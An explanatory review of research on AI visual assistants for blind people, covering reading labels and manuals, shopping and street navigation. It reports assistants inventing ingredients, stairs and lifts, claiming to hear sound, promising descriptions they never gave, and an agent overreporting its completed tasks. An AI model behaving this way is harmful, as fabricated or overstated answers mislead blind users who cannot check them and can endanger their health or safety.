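A made-up example shows how this can happen even when the picture favours the right answer. Suppose the blurred shape favours 1 over 2 by 60 to 40, while the wording favours 200 over 100 by 75 to 25. Multiplying these gives 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15 for "100" and 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30 for "200", so the wrong dose is twice as probable. Training teaches a real model to combine the two kinds of evidence in a similar way, though not by multiplying them as a separate step. In a sharp photo, the shape might favour the 1 by thousands to one, and the wording would hardly matter. With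 the blurred photo, the assistant just says "200 mg", without mentioning the blur or the one-in-three chance that the dose is 100.

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues did not trace the causes of individual slips, so this explanation is likely but unconfirmed. Classical software also misreads numbers, and these errors are harder to notice than misread words because a misread 100 is still a number, while a misread "Cheetos" is no longer a word. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite an evaluation by Granquist and colleagues in which two older tools, Seeing AI and the wearable camera OrCam, read 100% of the words in printed material such as magazines but only 13% on curved surfaces such as pill bottles. Blind people who once heard very little of a pill bottle's label now hear a fluent version that may be wrong.

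### Do current models still rewrite what they see?

*When Semantics Mislead Vision* (2025) found that models accurately recognised real words on signs and elsewhere in photos, but failed when meaningless strings replaced them. This is what we would expect if likely wording influences what a model reads.

Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, measured the effect on whole pages. They altered about 5% of the characters in 1,455 pages of web text in English, Chinese and Korean, turned the pages into sharp images, and asked 15 systems to extract the text. One kind of alteration was to shuffle the inner letters of a word, so that "problem" might become "prbolem". Since every letter was legible, a system that wrote "problem" had replaced the word on the page with a more likely one.

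Classical programs never rewrote the scrambled English words. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote 1.65% of them, and its successor, Gemini 3 Flash, rewrote none. Alibaba's small open model Qwen3.5-4B rewrote 27%, and olmOCR-2-7B, which was trained specifically to read documents, rewrote 59%. In Qwen3-VL-4B, another small model, scrambling some words also made errors in the untouched words up to 7.3 times as common, so a smudge in one line of a letter might affect how a model reads the next.

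Models can also produce words where a page has no legible text. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) compared classical programs with open models on 175 microfilmed pages, mostly typewritten, from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship. The researchers instructed the general-purpose models not to invent missing text and to write "[ilegible]" where they couldn't read it. Yet for one patch with no recoverable text, most of the models whose output the paper shows produced plausible words. The words differed between models, which suggests that they came from patterns the models had learned and not from faint traces on the page. Some models also added names to clearly legible lists, or replaced one country with another.

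These models still made far fewer errors overall. The usual measure is the word error rate, (S + D + I) / N, where S, D and I are the numbers of words replaced, left out and added, and N is the number of words on the page. On the median page, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 had a rate of 5%, compared with 22% for the best classical program. But this measure treats all words alike, so in a 200-word letter from a hospital, one wrong dose gives an error rate of 0.5%, the same as one wrong "the". The model is probably the better choice for getting the gist of a letter, but its low error rate is little help in judging whether it has read a particular number correctly.

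Training can reduce this kind of guessing. *Seeing is Believing?* (2025) tested models on identity cards, invoices and prescriptions with blurred, hidden or faint text. A fairly small model trained for the task answered without hallucination about 28 percentage points more often than GPT-4o.

The best current models make almost no mistakes on clean pages. *Render Before Reading* (2026), a paper about protecting AI agents from malicious instructions, tested transcription on up to 60 computer-made pages per model, with no blur, glare or curve. Gemini 3.1 Pro copied every word correctly. Two smaller models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano, correctly copied about 93% of the words classed as critical, though both scored 100% when they received the same pages as text instead of images.

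Google's newer models have thus largely stopped altering clear print, but some cheaper models still do it, so it is important for blind users to know which model an app uses. Neither test used photos taken by blind people, so the near-perfect scores don't show how often Gemini would now correctly read the dose on a pill bottle in such a photo.

### A tax form and a tube of skin medicine

Two participants in the American Foundation for the Blind's 2025 survey described errors AI made when helping them read. One used AI to help read and complete tax forms that didn't work with a screen reader. The AI gave incorrect information that would have caused serious filing mistakes, which the person discovered only by checking with a human. The other asked for the directions on a tube of skin medicine and was told to "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day." Hanuschock and Silverman don't name the tools or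 models involved.

The second answer was probably further from the truth, but it was much easier to catch because the person was holding a tube and knew that ointment isn't chewed. A wrong figure or instruction for a tax form still sounds plausible, and the person can't read the form to check it. They might learn of the mistake only months later, in a letter from the tax office. If the AI had told the second person to apply the ointment four times a day when the label said twice, holding the tube would not have helped them notice the error.

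This also means more accurate models could make the remaining errors harder to find. If better reading removes the absurd answers first, the errors left will mostly be wrong numbers and names in otherwise correct text. The survey can't show whether this is happening.

Privacy is one reason to have software read such papers. If a tool neither saved nor shared their images, 60% of people who used AI descriptions said they would rather have it read sensitive information than ask a person. If the tool shared the images with a technology company, only 17% of disabled users said they would prefer the AI.

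### Tables, blank spaces and PDF files

Software can recognise every word on a page and still read the words in an order that makes no sense. One person interviewed by Alharbi and colleagues tried to follow the recipe on a box of brownie mix, but Seeing AI read some nutrition information, then a few lines of recipe, then more nutrition information. It probably grouped words at the same height on the box, as if each line ran all the way across. This works for a single column but mixes up columns that are side by side. A student had similar trouble with a class schedule and could not tell which professor taught which class.

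Forms also contain parts that aren't words, such as checkboxes and blank spaces for answers. The Seeing AI app read the text next to a checkbox without mentioning the checkbox, and went from one question to the next without mentioning the space for an answer, so the listener didn't learn where to write.

The app also once announced that paperwork was due on October 1, when the page said "10/01", meaning January 10. It had apparently recognised the characters correctly and then expanded them into the wrong date, so even the older kind of tool can produce a fluent, believable mistake. If the user had asked to hear the exact characters, they could have noticed that the date was ambiguous.

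Conversational assistants have not solved the problems with layout. Padma Reddy, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Instructions*, interviewed 15 blind people about product manuals, which they read with a mix of older and newer apps. One followed a set of instructions for a while before realising that the app had mixed up two columns and that at least four steps were missing. Another photographed the English part of a bilingual sheet and got some of the Spanish as well. When a manual had several columns, most of the 15 waited until a sighted person could help or looked for a video instead.

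A PDF is easier to read when it contains the text itself, because nobody needs to photograph it. But a screen reader may read the text in a different order from the one on the page, and a scanned PDF may contain only pictures. The researchers also watched seven other blind people use manuals, including a bilingual PDF for a lamp timer. Three tried their screen readers first and got a jumble of English and Spanish. They then asked the experimenter to open the file on a laptop, and photographed the screen with their phones. Two more photographed the screen without trying a screen reader, so five of the seven turned digital text into a photo that could be crooked or out of focus.

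The other two gave the PDF to ChatGPT. This avoids using a camera, but six of the 15 interviewees said that uploading a whole PDF often produced irrelevant answers. Uploading it page by page gave more accurate answers but took much longer.

### Handwriting and other scripts

Handwriting is common on birthday cards, notes from school and forms that someone else has filled in. People in the survey by Karamolegkou and colleagues complained about handwriting, but the diary study gives no separate error rate for it. The 2026 transcription tests used computer-made or mainly typewritten pages, so their low error rates may not apply to a handwritten letter.

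There is more evidence of problems with scripts other than the Latin alphabet. In the 2023 interviews, one person couldn't read anything in Korean with Seeing AI or Envision AI, a similar app. A Khmer speaker said that few apps catered to Khmer. Another person tried to use Seeing AI to read a Quran with Arabic and English side by side. The app didn't support Arabic, and the Arabic text apparently caused it to miss the English too. Alharbi and colleagues cite estimates that commercial text recognition was 99% accurate for printed English but less than 75% accurate for printed Arabic.

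The table compares results from Lee and colleagues' page tests across three scripts. It shows the largest rise in each system's error rate, in percentage points, from any one kind of alteration. The Chinese figures count characters instead of words.

| System | English | Chinese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract (classical) | 0.72 | 0.70 | 3.59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.65 | 2.69 | 4.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.23 | 0.57 | 2.11 |
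| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.98 | 2.32 | 5.10 |

Gemini 3 Flash improved on its predecessor in all three languages, and in Korean it was less affected than the classical program. All four systems were still most affected in Korean. These results measure how much each system's errors increased compared with ordinary pages, so they show sensitivity to odd text rather than overall reading ability. Lee and colleagues did not test Arabic or Khmer.

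### Product manuals

A manual is a harder test than a label because the user has to act on the answer. In June and July 2025, Padma Reddy and colleagues observed seven people trying to assemble a desk organiser and a ring light, and to set a lamp timer and an alarm clock. After the participants had worked on the timer and the clock, the experimenter introduced a fault for them to find. They mostly used Be My AI, which then ran on GPT-4, together with Seeing AI and ChatGPT. They couldn't call sighted volunteers or watch videos, but could ask the experimenter for help when stuck. The time limits were roughly four times what sighted members of the research team had needed.

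Only one person, a former carpenter, finished a task without help, assembling the ring light in 10 of the 12 minutes allowed. The paper gives the overall completion rate as 2.4%, which matches one success in 42 attempts (7 people × 6 tasks) if setting and repairing the timer and clock count as separate tasks.

The researchers also measured the share of steps that people completed correctly without help. It averaged 48% for the ring light, 11% for both the desk organiser and setting the timer, and zero for every other task. The scoring was strict, since one mistake made all later steps count as wrong. The two repair tasks were also nearly impossible to solve by reading, because neither manual had troubleshooting advice.

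The best results came with the ring light, whose manual people relied on AI least to read. The manual was a web page with one action per step, and everyone read it with an ordinary screen reader, at least to get an overview. The ring light also had five parts that were easy to tell apart by touch.

Padma Reddy and colleagues found hallucinations in 64% of the AI responses. One response described an AM/PM slider that the alarm clock didn't have. Another said that the "time now" arrow on the timer was raised, although it could not be felt. The 64% figure isn't comparable with the 46% for text answers in the diaries, because many of the questions in this study were about diagrams, loose parts or what to do next. A long set of instructions also has more room for an error than a short answer about a label.

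Reading the manual correctly was often not enough either. About 80% of responses relied on colours, part labels or references to figures, even when people had explicitly asked for something they could feel. A blind person with several similar panels on the table can't tell which one to use when told to "Attach panel B", even though that may be exactly what the manual says. One participant finally wrote to Be My AI, "What the heck is A and B?" Sending a photo of the product often made the answers worse, because the app described the picture, for instance as a person holding a timer, instead of answering the question.

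One interviewee described setting up a printer that wouldn't start. The manual and Be My AI had both mentioned the protective tape on the cartridge, but the interviewee missed the instruction because there was so much other text. They had to wait for their partner to find the problem.

The study had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show how many failures were due to the assistants and how many to bad manuals. The experimenter's help offers a partial comparison. When someone asked, the experimenter described how each part felt, explained how to hold it, gave one action at a time and said how to check the result. For the desk organiser, the experimenter told people to feel each groove and make sure it held only one panel. People then asked for clarification almost 80% less often than they had with the AI. But the experimenter had a large advantage over an app working from a photo,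 because they knew the products and had learned from the earlier interviews what blind people wanted.

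## How do assistants help with shopping, and where do they fail?

Before reading a label in a shop, a blind shopper must find the right shelf and pick the right package from a row of similar ones, and many prefer human help for that. Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States in March 2025, all regular users of AI image descriptions. For reading a food label, 69% said they would mostly or always use AI alone, and 64% said the same about identifying an unknown item at home. But 55% leaned towards relying only on a sighted person when searching for a particular product in a shop, and 49% did when browsing there. One respondent explained that a person can usually guess where an item is, or already knows, while using AI alone would take longer.

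The research is similarly uneven. Researchers have good measurements of how well AI identifies a package in front of the camera, and a few of how well it guides a hand along a shelf. For finding the aisle, reading a price tag and paying, they have mostly proposals and demonstrations. The diaries that Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues collected include too few entries from shops to supply the missing evidence.

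### Finding the shop and the aisle

In *Perspectives From Canadian People With Visual Impairments in Everyday Environments*, focus group participants said that asking staff or bystanders for help was their most frequent strategy in all five settings they discussed. Some, however, said they felt more comfortable and in control with AI.

NYU Langone Health tested UNav, a phone app that gives step-by-step directions indoors and outdoors, with 20 blind and low-vision people. NYU Langone reports that they traveled faster and made fewer wrong turns with the app than with in-person directions. The test was about following a route, so it doesn't show whether the app could guide someone to the breakfast cereals in a supermarket.

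Researchers have tested in-store guidance mainly in mock-ups. In *Visual Impairment Spatial Awareness System for Indoor Navigation and Daily Activities*, a user followed spoken cues through a simulated grocery store, picked up items and went to the exit. The system relied on printed black-and-white markers to plan the route and recognise the shelves. A real supermarket would have to put up such markers and update them whenever it moved its stock.

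Aira's AI models can now help with tasks such as finding an item at the grocery store, according to Semafor's *How AI is making assistance for the visually impaired more accessible* (2026). The claim comes from Aira itself and includes no success rate.

### Reaching for the product

In *NaviSense*, Sridhar, Qiao and colleagues (2025) compared Be My AI, Ray-Ban Meta glasses and their own iPhone app, NaviSense. Each of 12 blind and low-vision people used these tools to fetch a milk carton, a pack of party cups and a box of rotini pasta from a four-tier shelf that held eight household items.

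| | Be My AI | Meta glasses | NaviSense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful retrievals | 85.7% | 55.9% | 95.4% |
| Average total time | 64 seconds | 41 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Average number of wrong items touched | 2.7 | 4.4 | 0.5 |

NaviSense uses a multimodal model only to find the requested item in a video frame. The iPhone's laser scanner then measures how far away the item is, and the phone tracks its position as the user moves. Spoken directions guide the user to the item, along with vibrations that speed up as the phone gets closer. Be My AI describes the shelf, and the user has to work out where to reach. Even so, the time from locating the item to picking it up hardly differed between the tools. NaviSense saved time over Be My AI mainly in locating the item, which took 16 seconds instead of 48.

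A supermarket shelf holds far more than eight items, and the participants already knew which shelf to search. NaviSense also had trouble with similar packages, mistaking penne for rotini in a separate test on video of cluttered scenes.

*A Multimodal Assistive System for Product Localization and Retrieval* (Ruan, Hamilton-Fletcher and colleagues, 2026) describes a wearable system from New York University that works in a similar way but can also correct the user. It has a small computer in a backpack, a camera on the strap and open-ear headphones. The user names a brand and product, and the system looks up a reference photo in Open Food Facts, a public database of more than four million foods. It then compares each package on the shelf with that photo, weighting general appearance at 70% and colour at 30%. Beeps in the left or right ear guide the hand, while an OpenAI model reports which part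 of the camera's view contains the product. If the hand touches something else, the model gives a correction such as "two products to the left".

The researchers tested the parts of this system on a mock shelf with 18 products. It found every product when the camera faced the shelf from one metre away, but only 56% from a metre and a half at a sharp angle. The quality of the spoken directions depended heavily on the model:

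| Model | Correct location from 1.5 metres (18 trials) | Correct directions after touching a nearby wrong product (168 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 94% | 88% |
| GPT-5-mini | 83% | 91% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 35% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% | 14% |

The last column combines results for the upper and lower shelves. Ruan and colleagues appear to have swapped two column headings in their table, since one score, 86.9%, is impossible with the eight trials they describe but matches 73 out of 84. If so, GPT-4o gave wrong directions about two-thirds of the time, and the two newest models did so about one time in ten. Studies that used GPT-4o may therefore understate how well current AI does this task.

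The corrections count kinds of product, not individual packages, because none of the models could reliably count packages. Someone told to move two products to the right has to feel where one kind ends and the next begins, which is hard if the boxes are all the same size. No blind person took part in these tests. CBS News' *NYU Langone researchers build AI-powered tools to improve accessibility for blind people* (2026) covered the centre's work on grocery and subway apps, but the mock-shelf tests still seem to be the centre's only measured results for grocery shopping.

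### Telling similar packages apart

Touch helps shoppers identify some foods more than others. *Emotional Effects in Object Recognition by the Visually Impaired People*, a supermarket study that did not involve AI, found that visually impaired shoppers recognised fruit better than pasta, and that they did worse than sighted shoppers particularly on pasta and frozen food. These foods usually come in boxes and bags that feel alike, so shoppers need the printed label to tell them apart.

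Garg and colleagues measured how well four models identify products in photos that blind people had taken for VizWiz. They used 1,859 photos that at least three of five sighted workers had been able to describe. The best model, GPT-4.1, identified 98% of the products in good photos. That fell to 75% when a photo was blurred, badly framed, rotated or otherwise flawed, and to 69% when it had several flaws. Rounded labels on cans and nutrition facts panels also lowered accuracy. Newer models may do better, but nobody seems to have published results for them on the same photos.

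People in the survey most often complained that a description was accurate but left out what they needed, such as which kind of beans a can contained. Other descriptions misidentified the product. An AI tool identified garlic powder as turmeric, and another answer identified frozen shrimp as frozen chicken. One person was told that a can of pears contained peaches, to which their husband was very allergic. That error would only have wasted a can of pears, but mistaking peaches for pears could have put him in hospital.

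Checking a product also takes time. Nearly half of the respondents said it usually took two to four minutes to get the information they wanted, and 63% needed two or three photos. At three minutes each, checking 20 items would take an hour.

An app can identify a product without reading the label by looking up its barcode number in a database, but the shopper has to find the barcode first. Seeing AI beeps to help with this. In the survey, 14 people praised the feature, while 27 had mixed or negative experiences. One called it "a game of hot and cold". An ordinary grocery barcode identifies only the product, so it can't give the package's expiry date.

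### Four product tasks with live video

Live video should make all this easier, since the user can turn a package while talking to the assistant. Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, tested this at the University of Michigan with six blind people and two with low vision. They used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice with Video, which OpenAI had released to subscribers on December 12, 2024. Each session lasted two hours, with two researchers present, and covered up to nine staged tasks. Five of them involved finding things or places and understanding surroundings, and four involved products:

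- describing a souvenir cup with colourful pictures and text
- comparing two spice bottles, one of oregano and one of chilli-lime seasoning
- sorting four spray bottles by brand and scent
- finding the chocolate bar with the most cocoa and the apple juice with the fewest calories, among three bars and three cartons

The study was exploratory and reports what happened in conversations, not a success rate for each task.

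ChatGPT did well when the relevant print was in view. One participant with low vision held up three chocolate bars and asked which had the most cocoa. ChatGPT correctly read out 70%, 55% and 65% from left to right and chose the left one. When a blind man asked it to read a chocolate label, it asked him to angle the bar to reduce the glare. He said he wasn't sure how, so it told him to tilt the bar away from the light. Once he did, it read the label. With a photo app, he would have had to take another picture to check whether the tilt had worked.

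ChatGPT was less helpful at telling users when to stop turning a product. One man said he would rotate a spice bottle and asked ChatGPT to tell him when it could read the main label. It agreed but stayed silent while he turned the bottle all the way round. The feature answered only when someone spoke, although it told another participant that it could describe things as he moved the camera. People had to keep repeating short questions. With the spray bottles, one participant had to ask much the same thing about each bottle, and another got ChatGPT to accept a scent that wasn't on the label.

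### Why a typical ingredient list is dangerous

One blind woman held up two spice bottles with the ingredient lists out of view and asked what was in them. ChatGPT replied that oregano is just dried leaves and that the chilli-lime blend "usually has chili pepper, salt, citric acid" and sometimes sugar or garlic. She asked for the ingredients listed on the bottles, but ChatGPT again listed typical ingredients and advised her to check the label. When she asked it to check the label for her, it gave the list a third time and asked whether she could read the label.

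These answers were ungrounded and would have suited almost any bottle of chilli-lime seasoning. ChatGPT should have asked her to turn the bottle. Another participant asked about the calories in the juice cartons and was told that juice typically has 150 to 170 per serving. The three cartons had 100, 100 and 35, so the answer was wrong for each of them and didn't help in choosing between them.

Answering from general knowledge is particularly dangerous for allergens, because people check labels to find the exceptions. Suppose 97 of 100 brands of a seasoning contain no mustard. An assistant that relies on what is typical will say "no mustard" for all 100, and will be wrong about the three that could harm someone with a mustard allergy. That person may already know that the seasoning doesn't normally contain mustard, in which case the answer adds only false reassurance. Asking again doesn't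 help if the second answer comes from the same general knowledge. Warnings about traces are even harder to guess, since they can depend on what else a factory makes.

In this conversation, words such as "usually" and "should" gave the woman a clue that the assistant had not read the label. An assistant that left them out would sound as if it had. In Garg and colleagues' survey, 37% of people said they would rely mainly on AI to check allergens, and more than half said they rarely or never had a sighted person check what AI told them about products.

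### Prices, dates and paying

There seems to be no published error rate for assistants reading price tags or expiry dates in shops. Only 23 of Garg and colleagues' 86 respondents said they would rely mainly on AI for expiry dates. Dates are often small and could be anywhere on the package. A price tag may be on the shelf edge under the wrong product, so an assistant can read the price correctly but match it to the wrong product.

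Evidence about checkouts is just as limited. Ruan and colleagues suggest that a model could match products with their price tags, find the shortest queue, or locate the card reader and PIN pad, but they propose these as future work and did not test them.

### Shopping online

Blind people who shop online don't have to find the right shelf, but product photos often lack useful descriptions. *Revamp* (2021) was an early attempt to let blind shoppers ask questions about a product page. It drew its answers from customer reviews, focusing on colour, logo, shape and size, and eight blind and low-vision people found the information useful. Such answers depend on a reviewer having mentioned the detail. A multimodal model can answer from the product photo instead, but the photo may not show the fabric or the back.

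Comparing products is also slow. Three of the six screen reader users interviewed for *LLM-Driven Optimization of HTML Structure to Support Screen Reader Navigation* (2025) had serious trouble with it because they had to switch between tabs to find each price and specification. Some asked AI to put the differences into a table that a screen reader can move through, but they preferred browsing websites themselves to having a virtual assistant do it. Prakash, Nayak and Venkatraman (2026) studied 25 blind shoppers over time and found that most arrived with a plan and used specific searches instead of browsing for the best deal. They may shop this way because pages take so long to hear, so the finding doesn't show that blind people don't want to browse.

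*From Compliance to Decision Confidence* (Ryskeldiev, Gillingham and Kobori, 2026) reviews 21 papers and argues that research has focused too much on whether a site's code meets accessibility rules, when what matters to shoppers is whether they can judge a product and the risk of buying it. A page could pass every technical check and still leave a blind person unsure whether a shirt would suit them.

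AI agents can operate the shopping website for the user. The user gives an instruction, and the agent reads the page's code or a picture of the screen, then clicks and types. *Toward Independent Online Shopping of the Visually Impaired Through Voice-based Computer-Using Agent* (Shin, Oh and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 Korean adults who were blind or had severe low vision as they shopped on Naver with OpenAI's Operator. A researcher typed in what they said to avoid speech recognition errors. All 12 asked for popular products and summaries of reviews. They could handle about three options at a time by ear, and they repeatedly wanted to double-check an item before it went into the basket.

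An earlier field study seems to justify their caution. In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave four blind and low-vision people an agent that used GPT-4 by default and recorded their requests for a week across shopping sites, calendars, email and other services. The agent reported completing 484 tasks, but the researchers judged that it had completed only 189 (39%) correctly. In 113 cases it clearly failed, for instance by adding a "cheapest" item without sorting by price. In the other 182, the agent made a choice that the instruction had left open, without asking the user.

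One participant asked for the cheapest sparkling water, and the agent picked one of several flavours at the same price. A sighted person would have seen the other flavours on the screen. In interviews about a sample of these tasks, participants had not known about the alternatives 95% of the time.

Peng and colleagues then built Morae, an agent based on GPT-4o that pauses to offer such choices. On tasks that required a pause, it succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 51% for Operator. On tasks that didn't, it succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 56% for Operator, partly because it sometimes stopped unnecessarily. Agents have become much more capable since then, which should reduce outright failures, but greater capability alone won't reveal which flavour someone likes.

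Neither study tested payment. Shin and colleagues left it out of the task, and Peng and colleagues instructed the agent in their field study not to place orders automatically.

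## Can an assistant guide a blind person through an unfamiliar place?

Assistants have done fairly well in tests of trip planning and much worse when people used them on foot. A person planning a trip from home has time to ask dozens of questions about a street, but needs a correct answer within a second or two when walking down it.

### Four kinds of help

Before a visit, people want to know things like what the entrance looks like or whether there is a pavement outside. They can still repeat a question, check a map, phone the café or change their plans.

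On arrival, the user stands still and asks what is there. A delay of a few seconds does no harm, but the answer has to describe the place as it is today. The user may rely on it when they start walking.

To find a landmark such as a door or lift, the user also needs a direction they can follow. The landmark's position relative to their body changes whenever they walk or turn, so even a correct answer soon goes out of date.

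Guidance for a person who is walking has to be fast and always correct. At a normal walking speed of 1.2 metres per second, a person covers 2.4 metres during a two-second delay, which is further than a white cane reaches. A ten-word warning then takes about four seconds to speak, in which time the person walks nearly five more metres. If the assistant's camera picks up a step three metres ahead, the person will reach it about half a second after the warning begins.

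The risk of a mistake also grows with each instruction on a route. If each instruction has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, a route with 20 instructions has a 36% chance of being free of mistakes (0.95²⁰). Some instructions are correct but incomplete. The legally blind people who compared GPT-5 with *Audo-Sight* pointed out that saying "walk straight" once doesn't correct a slight drift, and they wanted continuous updates on long straight stretches. A person who starts five degrees off course will be more than four metres to one side after 50 metres, possibly in the road.

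Guidance on foot is also harder to test, because someone has to walk real streets. *InSight* (2026) compared a phone assistant with Apple Maps on three routes, each in a separate area that none of the 21 participants had visited. Each route was about 300 metres long, with five turns and two crossings with traffic lights. All the participants used a white cane, but only three were blind. Most studies of conversational assistants have instead taken place at a desk or in a single building, or have used stored pictures.

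### Exploring a street from home

*StreetReaderAI* (Froehlich, Fiannaca and colleagues, 2025) made Google Street View usable without sight. The user presses the arrow keys to turn by 45 degrees or to move 5 to 15 metres. After each move, the program reads out map information, such as a café 12 metres to the left. The user can also ask Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash questions by voice or keyboard. During a chat, the program sends the model a picture of the new view after each move, along with the user's position, the direction they are facing and a list of nearby places. Earlier views stay in the conversation, so the model can answer that a bus stop the user has passed is now behind them.

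Eleven blind people, all white cane users, tried the program in a lab for up to two hours each. They investigated a bus stop, a playground and a Mexican restaurant, and ten of them then made a virtual walk to an ice cream shop in Minneapolis. The researchers sorted the replies to their questions as follows:

| Reply | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 703 | 86.3% |
| Partly correct | 26 | 3.2% |
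| Incorrect | 32 | 3.9% |
| Declined to answer | 54 | 6.6% |

(The counts add up to 815, but the paper gives a total of 816.) Most of the 54 refusals were appropriate, because the model had no access to the bus timetable, menu or more distant place the user asked about.

Without the refusals, at most 7.6% of the answers contained anything false, compared with 26.1% in the Cornell diaries. Differences in the pictures and questions probably explain much of this gap. Street View photos are usually sharp and well aimed, and the place names came from Google Maps. Only 15 of the 917 chat messages asked the model to read a sign, while more than a quarter of the answerable questions in the diaries were about text or graphics, which GPT-4o handled worst. The participants also asked about the same few places, so the 816 questions are not independent tests.

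In 20 of the 32 wrong answers, the model said that something, such as a bench or a bike rack, wasn't there when it was. Low image resolution may be one reason. A 90-degree view would take up about 4,200 pixels of the 16,733-pixel-wide panorama, but the model received each view as a picture only 640 pixels wide, in which a distant bike rack could be barely visible. The model was also inconsistent, telling some people about the bike rack at the Mexican restaurant and telling others that there wasn't one. People also asked whether there were stairs along a route, and a false "no" to that could lead to an injury. In another case, the model mistook a yellow speed bump for a pedestrian crossing.

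Keeping track of direction was difficult even when the user was at a desk. Users most often asked where they or an object were in relation to other things, and these questions made up 27% of messages. The model told one man that a café door was directly in front of him, not to his left or right. When he replied that he had thought the intersection was in front of him, the model agreed and said the door was slightly to the left.

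The ice cream shop was 107 metres from the starting point, about a minute and a half on foot. The virtual walk took nearly 14 minutes on average, with 28 changes of direction and 17 requests to the AI. That is reasonable for preparing a trip but far too slow for guidance during the walk itself. The study took place only in the lab, so it doesn't show whether exploring a street this way makes the real walk easier. The photos may also be out of date. One participant virtually visited a place he knew and realised that the photo had been taken when there was still a garage there.

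In *SceneScout*, Jain, Findlater and Gleason (2025) tested a similar prototype, developed at Apple, with ten blind and low-vision people. The prototype can describe a whole route in advance, one stretch of 30 to 40 metres at a time. At intersections, the model gets a 360-degree view so that it can describe the traffic and how to cross. The prototype used GPT-4o, according to A11y Paradise's summary of the paper.

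Jain and colleagues found that 72% of SceneScout's descriptions were accurate. Each description contains several statements, any of which can be wrong, so this figure doesn't necessarily mean that SceneScout is less reliable than StreetReaderAI. The errors were often believable, such as an added detail, misread text or an object in the wrong place. 95% of the descriptions covered things that were likely to stay the same, so old photos can still be useful. Participants wanted to use such previews but complained that positions were too vague and that some descriptions were based on assumptions about participants' abilities.

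### Five tasks with live video

Street imagery mostly stops at the front door, while a live camera can show the inside of a building as it is now. The eight people who compared spice bottles and juice cartons for Chang and colleagues also used ChatGPT's live video for five tasks involving places:

| Task | What was there |
|---|---|
| Find an umbrella in a room | A folded umbrella on the table in front of the participant |
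| Find the stairs or a lift | Both in view down the hallway, 20 feet (6 metres) to the left |
| Get to know an atrium, to chat about it with sighted friends | A spiral staircase and all the floors above |
| Find a sheltered bench for reading | Covered benches at the entrance of the next building |
| Describe a pickup spot to a driver | Buildings, swings and pavements nearby, and a car park in the distance |

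In the umbrella task, ChatGPT suggested that one woman check near the door, under the table, or in a bag or drawer. These were sensible suggestions, and she liked them, but the umbrella was on the table. ChatGPT also told one participant that the umbrella was "inside your bed" and asked another whether it could be on a coat rack, though the room had neither.

The answers about stairs and lifts were more dangerous. ChatGPT told one woman that it saw a staircase behind her. Her phone was pointing forward, so the camera could not have shown one, and the researchers' video confirmed that there was none. Another woman was facing a wooden door when ChatGPT told her that the lift should be behind it. When she asked how it knew, it replied that it had assumed this from "typical building layouts". The same ungrounded guessing produced the typical ingredients for the spice bottles, but here the user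 might have walked through the door.

The atrium should have been the easiest place for ChatGPT, because the participant could stand still and a small mistake about the décor would have affected only the conversation. Chang and colleagues quote no exchanges from this task, but they found that ChatGPT generally did best with clear, static views.

Outdoors, two participants got directions that ignored where they had already walked. At a pickup spot, a blind man said he knew he was facing the building and asked what he could mention to his driver. ChatGPT said that it could "hear the sound" and that he was near a building with an interesting canopy. It added that he could mention any pillars or columns around him, which he would have had to see. When he asked whether it was really processing sound, it said it was not. The canopy might have helped a driver find him, but he had no way of knowing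 whether it existed.

### Why live guidance broke down

All eight participants tried and failed to get ChatGPT to describe things continuously. One man told it that he didn't think it would describe anything new unless he asked. ChatGPT replied that there was "no need to ask specific questions". He told it to go ahead, and it described the wall panels, a screen and part of the table. Then he panned the camera around the room, heard nothing more, and said that ChatGPT was lying to him.

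ChatGPT replied only when someone spoke, as it had when one man turned a spice bottle in front of the camera. A new object coming into view did not prompt a reply. A promise to speak up sounded natural in conversation, but the system did not act on it. One woman asked "Do you see the umbrella?" eighteen times before she located it. The silence between questions could mean that the path was clear or that the assistant was not checking. Another participant, walking through an unfamiliar area, had to keep asking whether she was still going the right way.

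ChatGPT also lost track of where people had been, sending two of them back to parts of the room they had already searched for the umbrella. Outdoors, it told one woman to turn around when she had already done so, which would have pointed her in the wrong direction again. A phrase like "behind you" is only correct while the user keeps facing the same way. To update it, a system has to know how far the user has turned, and shaky phone video gives only indirect evidence. StreetReaderAI's task was easier because each turn was exactly 45 degrees and the program gave the model the new direction every time. That may be why it often got directions relative to the user right, but the two studies used different models, so comparing them can't confirm this.

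ChatGPT also repeatedly treated blind people as if they could see. It asked a woman looking for an entrance whether there were any signs or doors in front of her, and asked another whether she noticed any signs or landmarks. It advised one participant to check a sign or ask someone nearby. She thought this advice might make a blind person feel dismissed, particularly one who prefers not to let strangers know about their blindness.

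Telling ChatGPT that they were blind didn't help participants much. One man began his conversations by explaining that he was blind and in an unfamiliar room, but the descriptions he got were no more useful. "I told it I can't see. It doesn't seem to comprehend," another participant said. The app's designers had also failed to account for blind users. When the video started, a warning not to use it for live navigation appeared briefly on the screen, but screen reader users could not access it.

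ChatGPT's cheerful tone made these problems worse. It told people "You're almost there! Just a few steps forward" after it had sent them the wrong way. One woman worried that it would say something like this to someone about to step off an edge.

### How people used it alongside the cane

The participants nevertheless found uses for the descriptions, mainly by asking about things they could not learn from their other methods of getting around. Inside a room, they traced the walls and tables with their hands and asked whether the umbrella was there or anything was in the way. In the hallway, they seldom asked about obstacles because they had their canes, which reliably detect what is within a step or two. They asked instead about lifts and signs, which a cane cannot detect from a distance.

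Similarly, one woman could hear people talking and knew roughly where they were, but she wanted ChatGPT to tell her about the seats she might walk into. Another thought descriptions could complement satellite navigation, which gives the route but doesn't describe what is along it.

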